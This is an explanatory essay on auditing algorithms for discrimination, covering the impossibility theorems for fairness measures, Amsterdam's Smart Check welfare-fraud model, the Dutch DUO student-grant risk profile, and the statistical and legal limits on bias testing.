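Precision, or PPV for "positive predictive value", determines how many false positives come with them. If PPV is 0.6, there are 0.4 / 0.6 false positives for every true one. In general there are (1 − PPV) / PPV. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't have the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

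FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are equal. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so any difference in base rates makes the false positive rates differ. Here is an invented example with a precision and a true positive rate of 0.6 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
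| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with an error | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Errors the model finds (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Applications it flags | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags (40% of flags) | 200 | 80 |
| Applications in order | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 80 / 800 = 10% |

The model finds the same share of errors in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But an honest applicant in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as one in the other group. Group A has more errors, so it gets more flags, including more wrong ones, and the wrong flags are spread across fewer honest people.

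The office could require a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, but then the groups would differ on another measure. If the model still found 300 errors in group A, it could make only 50 wrong flags there. Its precision would be 86% in group A and 60% in group B, so caseworkers would have good reason to take flags on group B less seriously. If precision stayed at 60% in both groups, the model could find only 75 of the 500 errors in group A. It would then miss 85% of errors in group A and 40% in group B.

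The size of the conflict depends on how far apart the base rates are. With base rates of 21% and 20%, the false positive rates in this example would be 10.6% and 10%, which hardly matters. When two groups have similar base rates, an organisation therefore can't attribute a large gap in their false positive rates to the difference in base rates.

Lighthouse's figures imply that base rates in the Smart Check data differed, with about 60% of non-Dutch applications needing investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch ones. If the model had had the same precision and true positive rate for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, the higher base rate alone would have given them a false positive rate of about 43%, compared with the actual rate of 44%.

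Base rates depend on what investigators recorded as a problem, so the arithmetic alone cannot show that the gap is free of discrimination. Lighthouse warns that caseworkers may have been more likely to wrongly label non-Dutch people as worth investigating, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were harder on migrants, part of the difference in base rates results from discrimination. The formula also holds for biased records, so an auditor should find out how the organisation established the outcomes before accepting base rates as a justification for the gap.

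### The COMPAS dispute and the theorems

Researchers worked out the conflict during an argument about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica reported that COMPAS was more likely to overestimate the risk for Black defendants and to underestimate it for white defendants. Other analysts objected to ProPublica's methods and observed that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

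Both sides could be right because they measured different things. ProPublica grouped people by whether they reoffended and checked how the tool had labelled them, while its critics grouped people by score and checked how many reoffended.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no scoring method can generally satisfy both sides. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups. The last two conditions, called balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class, extend the idea of equal false positive and false negative rates from flags to scores.

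The core of the proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate *p*. Therefore:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which means (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

Suppose the base rates are 50% and 20%, and *x* is 0.2 in both groups. Then *y* has to be 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. The balance conditions require *y* to be the same in both groups, so the conditions cannot all hold. With different base rates, the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the model predicts perfectly.

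Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a panel of experienced judges would face the same conflict.

The formula for the false positive rate derived above comes from Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) and covers the more common case in which a tool sorts people into two categories. In the COMPAS data, the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among Black defendants. A tool with equal precision and equal true positive rates across groups would therefore have wrongly labelled as high-risk a larger share of the Black defendants who did not reoffend. These records are also open to question because they show who was rearrested, which depends partly on where the police look.

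### What escapes the conflict

The measures don't conflict if the base rates are equal, so a model can be fair on all of them. Equal base rates don't guarantee fairness, though, because a developer could still build a model that misses most errors by men and wrongly flags most women.

Perfect prediction also avoids the conflict, though nobody can expect it when predicting human behaviour. For yes-or-no decisions, a model can avoid the conflict even if it misses some cases, as long as its flags are never wrong. Its false positive rate is then zero in every group, whatever the base rates. A rule that flags only claims by people who have died might come close to this, but most fraud models do not.

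The remaining option is to give up one of the measures. For example, an office could select 10% of applications by lottery. Every group would then have a selection rate of 10%, a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 90%, so the lottery would be fair on these three measures but miss nine in ten errors. Only precision would differ, because checks find errors more often in groups where errors are more common.

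### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were sending suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting or visit their homes. The investigators found no evidence of wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find wrongdoing in a higher share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

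The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each feature adds to the score. The model would flag applications that scored above 0.56 for further investigation. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, an enforcement employee would first check whether a flagged application was worth investigating, and another employee would make the final decision on the benefit.

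When the city consulted on the project, its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved it, but the Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. It argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all applicants was disproportionate.

The city chose the false positive share as its main fairness measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is the number of wrong flags in a group divided by the number of people in that group. The city decided against comparing precision because it considered precision a measure of efficiency, not of the effect on vulnerable groups.

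The denominator in the city's measure includes people whose applications really do have errors, so the measure can hide differences in the risk to honest applicants. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 people in each of the two invented groups above. The false positive share is 10% in both, but those 100 people are 20% of the 500 honest applicants in group A and 12.5% of the 800 in group B. An honest applicant in group A is therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged, even though the burden on the two groups is equal.

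#### The first model

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Without this comparison, the city would have known that the model was biased but not whether it was better or worse than the existing process. Lighthouse concluded that the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

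#### Reweighting

The developers then tried reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not. They gave less weight to the opposite cases.

In the usual version of this technique, the weights make the groups' base rates equal. Suppose the training data contain 400 non-Western applicants, of whom 240 (60%) needed investigation, and 600 Western applicants, of whom 270 (45%) did. The overall rate is 51%. The developers would count each of the 240 as 0.85 of a case, for a weighted total of 204 (51% of 400), and each of the 270 as about 1.13 cases, for a total of 306 (51% of 600). They would also reweight the applicants who did not need investigation so that each group keeps its size. Origin no longer predicts the outcome in the weighted data, so the model is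 less likely to add points for features that mostly reveal origin.

It seemed to work on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. The city announced in the public register that, for almost all sensitive characteristics, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did.

Other measures had got worse. Lighthouse found that the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially. The first model had been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis didn't look at whether applicants had children.

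The theorems rule out closing every gap at once when base rates differ, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse slightly overstates the case when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. Reweighting, however, tends to shift errors between groups because it gives a model no new information about anyone.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model can be fair to migrants overall and to women overall but still treat migrant women badly. For example, if a model wrongly flagged 15% of migrant women and of Dutch men but only 5% of migrant men and of Dutch women, and the four groups were the same size, the rate of wrong flags would be 10% for men, women, migrants and Dutch people alike.

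#### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse dates the pilot to between June and August, while the register has it running from April to July. The direction of the bias had reversed:

| Process | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrong flags more likely for Dutch applicants | More likely for women |
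| First model, test data | About 30% more likely for non-Dutch applicants | 14% more likely for men |
| Reweighted model, test data | Almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants | Difference remained |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | More likely for Dutch applicants | 22% more likely for women |

The model also failed at its main task. It flagged more applications than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding those that needed investigation.

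The threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the excess flags. It suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the wider population of beneficiaries. Lighthouse considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Reweighting may have contributed to the reversal. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) concludes from simulations that the technique can be effective when groups should have equal selection rates and there is evidence that bias leads to too many selections in one group and too few in another. Amsterdam instead wanted an equal share of wrong flags. The paper also warns that the drawbacks of reweighting don't show up in overall accuracy or in comparisons of selection rates, and advises checking each group's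 error rates before and after. Amsterdam did check for wrong flags, but its test data came from applications at least a year older than those in the pilot. Chance could also have contributed, because only some of the 1,600 applicants were wrongly flagged, and fewer still in each group.

#### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted about another year to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

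The decision sent the work back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept, and Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. The question is fair, but the pilot gave the city little reason to prefer the model, which had biases similar to the caseworkers' and led to more investigations. De Zwart doubts that governments should use data on past behaviour to judge their citizens at all. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

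### Choosing a measure

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately do not recommend a measure. One approach is to compare error rates for the mistake that hurts people most. In a fraud check, a wrong flag can delay the money someone needs for rent, so the auditor would compare false positive rates. A model that detects sepsis does more harm when it misses a patient, so false negative rates matter more. They also matter more when a charity uses a score to decide which families to help first, because the score may miss families in need.

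This is probably the best starting point, because it makes the auditor consider what happens to people after the model scores them. But people can disagree about what counts as harm. Amsterdam focused on needless investigations, but it also aimed to prevent debt, and an applicant whose error nobody notices may later have to repay months of benefits. If that counts as harm, the first model's false negative rates also matter, and they were higher for Dutch applicants.

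Auditors can also take the criterion from the law. They then don't have to invent one, and the audited body can't dismiss it as a matter of taste. But the law seldom specifies a statistic, and even when it does, it can change, as the four-fifths rule shows.

Auditors can also report several measures and leave the choice to readers. This prevents an organisation from publishing only the measure on which it does well. But Lighthouse had results for eight ways of dividing applicants into groups, which, with the five measures in the table at the start, makes 40 comparisons for every version of the model. With that many, both critics and defenders of the model could always find results to support their view. Even if the model were fair, a test that raises a false alarm one time in twenty would find two gaps on average.

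An audit can combine these approaches. Before seeing any results, the auditor and the audited body can choose a main measure based on the harm and agree on how large a gap is acceptable. The auditor then reports the result for that measure along with the four counts for each group, from which anyone can calculate the other measures except calibration, which requires the scores.

### Why European law does not reduce to one number

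European non-discrimination law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In an indirect discrimination case, a court must decide whom to compare, whether a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, and whether the organisation can justify the rule.

The choice of comparison group can change the result. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch research report, defines direct discrimination by comparison with someone "in a comparable situation", and the same issue arises for indirect discrimination. Suppose women make up 50% of a city's residents, 60% of its welfare applicants and 60% of the applicants a model flags. Women are then over-represented among flagged applicants compared with all residents, but not compared with all applicants. Deciding which people are in a comparable situation is a legal judgement.

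The court then has to decide whether the disadvantage is the flag, the investigation that follows or the delay in payment. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), a paper on the audit of a student-grant system, cites two judgments that show how the EU's Court of Justice has approached this. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store had largely excluded part-time workers from its company pension, and most of those affected were women. In *Elbal Moreno* (2012), Spain's pension rules required part-time workers to contribute for proportionally longer, and at least 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women. In both cases the numbers were evidence of a disadvantage, but the employer or the state could still try to justify the rule.

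To justify a rule, an organisation has to show that the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Preventing incorrect payments is a legitimate aim. A model is an appropriate way to prevent them only if it works, so its accuracy matters legally. Whether it is necessary depends on the alternatives. Suppose one model finds errors in 60 of every 100 applications it flags, and its false positive rate is four times as high for migrants as for others. If another model finds errors in 58 of every 100 and its false positive rate is only 1.5 times as high for migrants, the organisation would struggle to argue that it needs the first model, though it might succeed if the second found errors in only 20.

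The same gap between groups can therefore be lawful in one system and unlawful in another. Amsterdam never had to defend Smart Check in court. If it had, the city would have had to explain why it needed a model that flagged more people than its caseworkers did and was barely better at finding the applications that needed investigation. That might have been a bigger problem than the size of the gaps in the pilot.

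## How can discrimination be tested when the data are missing or too few?

To test a model for discrimination, auditors need to know each person's group and which of the model's results were right, and they need enough people in each group to tell a real difference from chance. Public bodies often can't supply all of this. When auditors first examined how the Dutch student-grant agency looked for misuse, they had no data on students' origins, knew the outcome for only about 1% of students, and had random samples of a few hundred.

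### How the agency chose students to check

The agency, DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs), pays students a higher grant if they live away from their parents. In 2024, a university student received €274.90 a month if living away from home and €110.30 if living with their parents, according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*. Some students claimed the higher grant while living with their parents. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check.

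The profile was a set of fixed rules rather than a learned model. It used three features: the type of education, the student's age, and the distance between the student's registered address and the parents' address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, published the full scoring table. Age and distance together gave a number of points, and the type of education multiplied them:

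risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + correction)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The correction added as many as 30 points for certain mismatches between the ages in DUO's records and those in the municipal register. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

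Two 19-year-olds who each live seven kilometres from their parents and have no correction would both get 65 points for age and distance. If one is at university and the other is at the lowest vocational levels, the university student would score 52 (medium risk) and the vocational student 78 (high risk).

DUO's officials then went through the students in each region in order of score and chose by hand whom to visit. Among other things, they looked for students registered with relatives or in a home with many residents for its size. Their instructions excluded student houses. If they concluded that a student did not live at the registered address, DUO could reclaim the extra money and impose a fine.

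### Guessing from names and addresses

None of the three features refers to origin, and DUO's records did not show who had a migration background. Journalists who investigated the checks in 2023 therefore asked 32 lawyers about the students they had represented against DUO. According to the lawyers, 367 of the 376 students (97.6%) had a migration background.

The figure was alarming enough for the minister to stop the profile and commission research, but it covered only students who had hired one of these lawyers and did not show how many students with the same background DUO had left alone. The consulting firm PwC then used migration statistics for postcodes, but could not establish with certainty that DUO had treated equal cases equally.

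An auditor can get more precise estimates by combining surnames with addresses, as Elliott and colleagues did in 2009 with the US Census Bureau's surname list. Suppose 20% of a city's residents have a migration background, and 60% of people with a certain surname do. The odds for someone with that surname are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Suppose this person also lives in a district where 40% of residents have a migration background. The odds there are 0.67, compared with 0.25 in the whole city, so living in the district multiplies the person's odds by 2.67. The combined odds are 4, or a probability of 80%. The calculation assumes that surnames are unrelated to where people live, both among people with a migration background and among those without one.

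Mistakes in guessing who belongs to a group usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a model flags 20% of 2,000 migrants and 10% of 8,000 other people. The auditor's method correctly identifies 80% of the migrants and 90% of the others. It therefore labels 2,400 people as migrants, of whom 1,600 are migrants and 800 are not. The model flagged 400 of these 2,400 people, or 16.7%, and 10.5% of the people labelled as non-migrants. The auditor would measure a gap of about six percentage points, when the true gap is ten.

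This example assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to the flags. If a model adds points for living in a certain district, and the auditor uses the same district to guess origin, the gap can look larger than it is. People from other groups who live there get more flags, and the auditor is also more likely to count them as migrants.

Names also predict ethnic origin poorly for people of mixed parentage. A student with a Dutch father and a mother born in Suriname may have a Dutch surname. For these reasons, an auditor should use the probabilities only to estimate group totals and should not share them with caseworkers. A guess about someone's ethnic origin is probably also legally sensitive data, so guessing doesn't avoid the legal limits described below.

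### Asking people

A voluntary survey lets people describe themselves, and it can cover characteristics that a name doesn't reveal, such as religion or disability. The main problem is that the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

Suppose a model flags 20% of one group and 10% of another, with 1,000 people in each. Half of the flagged and half of the unflagged people in each group answer the survey, except that only a quarter of the flagged people in the first group do, because they distrust the agency. The auditor hears from 50 flagged and 400 unflagged people in the first group, a flag rate of 11.1%. The rate in the second group is still 10%, so the measured gap is 1.1 percentage points instead of 10.

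An agency can reduce this error by asking everyone when they apply, before it makes any decision, and storing the answers where caseworkers can't see them. Applicants may still worry that the answer will count against them, and an agency accused of discrimination will find it hard to reassure them.

### Linking records at a statistics office

The most accurate remedy is usually to involve an organisation that already holds the missing data. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that DUO hired, could not test for bias by migration background in its first report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), because it had no data from Statistics Netherlands. In May 2024 the statistics office supplied only the number of students in each group, which it had counted by combining DUO's records with the countries of birth of students and their parents. It rounded these numbers to the nearest ten and published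 nothing about groups smaller than ten.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports the results. The table covers the students who had the higher grant in February 2014. A non-European background means that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

| Stage | Number of students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the higher grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
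| Rated high-risk by the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Visited | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, 6.2 times as likely to be on the list for a visit, and 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong. The figures imply that officials visited about 3.2% of students with a non-European background, compared with 0.5% of students of Dutch origin.

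Two of the three features, education level and distance from parents, acted as proxies for a non-European background. In 2014, 63.3% of students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. The share was about 42% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset the effect of these two features, because students with a non-European background were older on average and the profile gave older students fewer points.

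The manual selection added more to the disparity than the profile did. Among students whom the profile had rated high-risk, officials were 5.5 times as likely to select one with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin. An auditor who tested only the algorithm would have missed this. Algorithm Audit did not examine how the difference arose. It found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and noted that the instructions could have caused the difference, for example by excluding student houses.

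The 2019 results show that a single statistic can mislead an auditor into clearing a profile. Students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating (0.9 times as likely). Many in the non-European group had no known parental address, so the profile gave them a score of zero and put them in a separate "unknown" category. Children of non-European migrants were still over-represented among the high-risk students, and officials still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

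Linkage has limits even when a statistics office cooperates. Students whose grandparents migrated count as Dutch, so the audit couldn't show whether DUO treated them differently. The auditors also received totals for the 1,401 groups they had requested, not individual records, so they couldn't compare other combinations of features.

### Clustering without group labels

If nobody can supply data on group membership, an auditor can search for groups that the model treats differently and then try to work out who is in them. Holstege and colleagues tested this approach on DUO's profile, using a tool that clusters people.

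The auditor first chooses what to measure, in this case whether the profile rated a student high-risk. The tool starts with all students in a single cluster. It takes the cluster in which the measure varies most and splits it in two, grouping together students with similar education, age and distance. It keeps the split if both new clusters are large enough and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than the original cluster's. The tool continues splitting clusters this way until no acceptable split remains.

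A program that searches for the group with the most flags will always find one, even if the differences are due to chance. The tool therefore forms the clusters using 80% of the students and tests the differences on the remaining 20%. It also requires stronger evidence when it tests several clusters.

For 2014 it found three clusters:

| Typical students | Number | Rated high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
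|---|---|---|---|
| University students, often aged 19–20, living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly in higher professional education, with no clear age pattern | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The clusters match the disparity already found in the official statistics. This is encouraging, but DUO was an easy case. The tool's only inputs were the three features used to calculate the profile's score, so its clusters largely reproduced the scoring table. An auditor could have seen from the table alone that vocational students living near their parents get high scores.

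The tool also could not identify the group as migrants. Holstege and colleagues estimated the shares in the last column afterwards, from figures supplied by Statistics Netherlands. Without those figures, an auditor would have had to suspect that education and distance were related to migration background and find evidence elsewhere. The analysis also left out the 34,050 students in the "unknown" category, about 38% of whom had a non-European background, and did not cover the manual selection.

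Clustering is probably more useful when a learned model has hundreds of features, because nobody can then find the worst-treated group by reading a table. The paper presents the tool as a starting point for human experts, who still have to judge whether a difference amounts to discrimination.

### The apology and what followed

The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, two months before the data on origin arrived. It based the apology on the research then available and on the selection criteria, which only seemed neutral. When the official figures came, education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf wrote that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*.

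In April 2024 the ministry sent letters of apology to about 5,000 students whom DUO had visited since 2019. It did not write to those visited earlier, because under the privacy rules it no longer had their personal data. In November the government announced that it would reverse all decisions since 2012 that resulted from the profile and would compensate the students. Holstege and colleagues put the cost of the plan at €61 million.

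By then a district court had annulled one of DUO's decisions because a discriminatory profile had led to the check. The Dutch data protection authority had also found the profile discriminatory. According to DataGuidance, the authority concluded that the risk factors rested on "experience and common sense" without objective justification.

The investigators disagree about whether anyone could have known about the bias earlier. The selection criteria had been public since 2012, and Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about bias. Amnesty International reports that DUO's employees and lawyers had raised concerns, and that the agency did not investigate them sufficiently. In 2019, after a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked whether the profile discriminated directly. It concluded that the profile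 did not, and seems not to have considered indirect discrimination.

Amnesty also argues that the profile discriminated by social and economic status, because it automatically gave vocational students higher scores. The government has not explicitly accepted this. An auditor can establish the difference in treatment without data on origin, because the factors of 1.2 and 0.8 are in the rules. The dispute is about whether DUO could justify the difference.

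The government has said it wants to develop a new risk-based system. A state commission on discrimination and racism has since advised public bodies to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or gender. An auditor can therefore usually compare men with women using ordinary records, but needs a specific exception to compare ethnic groups.

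The AI Act originally provided such an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them. An amendment of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The preamble explains that bias can also result from how an organisation uses a system, and gives the example of risk-scoring tools for permit applications, which can prevent certain groups from getting public services.

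The exception is in the new Article 4a. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an organisation may use sensitive data only if this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. It must also be unable to do so with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records. The organisation must limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias. For the newly added organisations and systems, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

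The European Commission had proposed the weaker standard of "necessary". In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the stricter one, as the National Law Review reported, and the Parliament and Council did so. The digital rights network EDRi remains critical, and its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists the processing of sensitive data among the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards.

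Article 4a permits tests for bias but doesn't require them, so an agency that doesn't want to know about bias can still choose not to collect the data. The preamble mentions providers and users but not outside auditors, who would presumably have to work through one of them. The duty to delete the data also makes it harder for a second auditor to repeat the test. The first auditor could at least keep the totals for each group, if the totals are large enough to protect individuals.

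It is also unclear whether the exception would cover a profile like DUO's. Algorithm Audit states that the profile used no artificial intelligence, and Amnesty International is unsure whether such fixed rules fall under the AI Act. An agency might therefore have less freedom to test a simple scoring table than a complicated learned model. To test the table, it would have to find another exception in data protection law or, like DUO, ask a statistics office for totals.

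### When officials know the outcome only for people they checked

Even with perfect data on origin, an auditor would not know which of the 248,650 students were misusing the grant in 2014, because DUO had established this only for those it investigated. The same problem affects most fraud models, and it can make two equally honest groups look very different.

Suppose 5% of students in each of two groups misuse the grant, and each group has 10,000 students. Officials check 1,000 students in the first group and 100 in the second, and find misuse in 20% of checks in each group. DUO's records would contain 200 cases from the first group and 20 from the second. A model trained on these records, with every unchecked student counted as honest, would estimate that the first group was ten times as risky. Officials who used the model to choose whom to check would then return to that group and find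 more cases there.

Algorithm Audit calls this a magnifying-glass effect and attributes most of the misuse found among students with a non-European background to excessive checking. But the published figures imply that officials found misuse in about 60% of visits to these students and 17% of visits to everyone else. More checking would explain a larger number of cases but not, by itself, a higher share of visits that found misuse.

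The higher share does not show that DUO's extra visits were justified, because the visited students were not typical of their groups. Officials had used other information to choose them, and may have used it differently for different students. Officials also decided what counted as misuse, sometimes after little more than a few conversations with neighbours, according to Erasmus Magazine. DUO lost one in four of the court cases that students brought. If officials were quicker to disbelieve students with a migration background, the 60% would partly reflect that. The auditors could not examine whether the visits were biased.

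Some findings hold despite this uncertainty. The ratio of 6.2 concerns who was selected, so it doesn't depend on who was honest. The ratio of 3.0 for visits that found nothing depends on the officials' conclusions, but barely on how much misuse remained undiscovered. Algorithm Audit divided the number of these visits by all students in each group. Ideally, it would have divided by only the honest students. If a tenth of one group and nobody in the other had misused the grant, the correct ratio would be between 2.7 and 3.3.

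An agency has to check some people at random to learn how common misuse is in each group. DUO did this in 2014 and 2017 and found misuse in 3.6% and 3.8% of cases, but it found misuse in 38.9% of the students selected through the normal process in 2014. Algorithm Audit therefore calls the process effective, although the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the profile and how much to the officials.

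The auditors also used the random samples to test whether the profile's features were related to misuse. They found consistent evidence for some categories of distance, but not enough for education or age. Education was one of the two features that worked against students with a non-European background, and without enough evidence DUO would have struggled to show that using it was necessary.

The British benefits department's random control group serves the same purpose, but its results still depend on the caseworkers' judgement. If fraud is rare, even a large control group contains few fraud cases to compare by age or nationality.

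### When the model predicts a stand-in

Sometimes nobody records the outcome that matters, and developers train the model to predict something else. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known example, a commercial model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

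The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The model learned this pattern from the cost data and gave Black patients lower scores. Cost seems a reasonable substitute for a direct measure of illness because sicker people generally need more treatment, but here it also reflected unequal access to care.

The researchers had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital, including diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if they scored above a threshold. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If equally ill patients had been equally likely to be selected, the share of Black patients in the selected group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

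The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. An auditor who compared its predictions with the outcome in the training data would have found little wrong, because the fault was in the choice of outcome. The researchers found this fault only because they had a separate measure of health. They worked with the developer to train a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

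An auditor of a fraud model can ask the same question about the model's target. "An official recorded misuse" is a stand-in for misuse, and "the agency reclaimed money" is a weaker one because it includes honest mistakes. The auditor can check the target by having experienced staff review a sample of old cases without seeing the original decision or the person's name, then comparing the results by group.

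### How many people a test needs

Algorithm Audit could not use DUO's random samples to compare misuse by origin because they contained too few cases. The samples covered 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. At a misuse rate of 3.6%, the 2014 sample would have included about 14 cases. If that sample matched the student population, about 85 of its students had a non-European background, and with the same misuse rate in every group, about three of them would have been cases. One case more or fewer would have changed the group's rate by more than a percentage point.

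An auditor can calculate in advance how many people a test needs. She has to choose two numbers. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm if the groups are really equal, and most researchers set it at 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and 80% is a common target. For two groups of equal size with flag rates of p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is approximately:

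n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To tell a flag rate of 10% from one of 12%, the auditor needs:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

With 500 people in each group, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 17%. Smaller differences need far more data, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people required. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 11% takes about 14,700 people in each group.

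A large majority group doesn't make up for a small minority group. If the minority has 1,000 people and a true flag rate of 12%, and the majority's rate is 10%, the auditor has only about an even chance of detecting the difference, even if the majority has millions of members.

The same method shows that DUO would have needed a random sample of about 2,100 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in misuse rates, if the rate was 3.6% among most students and twice as high among those with a non-European background. DUO visited more students than that in 2014, so the test was feasible, but more than 95% of the visits would have been to honest students. After stopping the profile in 2023, the minister told DUO to select students at random, which will gradually produce this kind of data.

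An auditor can sometimes get a larger sample by combining several years, if the population and the system have stayed the same. Holstege and colleagues couldn't do this for DUO because from 2015 only new students in vocational education could get the grant, so they analysed 2014 and 2019 separately. An auditor can also deliberately include more people from a small group. This is harmless when rerunning old records, but choosing more migrants for home visits to test for discrimination would itself treat them worse.

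### Smaller groups and repeated tests

The shortage of data gets worse when an auditor looks at combinations of characteristics, such as migrant women with a disability. Suppose an agency has records of 10,000 applicants. Dividing them by sex, three categories of origin, five age groups and disability produces 60 groups with an average of 167 people, and some groups will have far fewer. If a statistics office publishes nothing about groups under ten, it may remove the people the auditor is worried about, and rounding to the nearest ten can distort the figures for the rest.

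Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. On a perfectly fair model, 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one, and 60 tests have a 95% chance.

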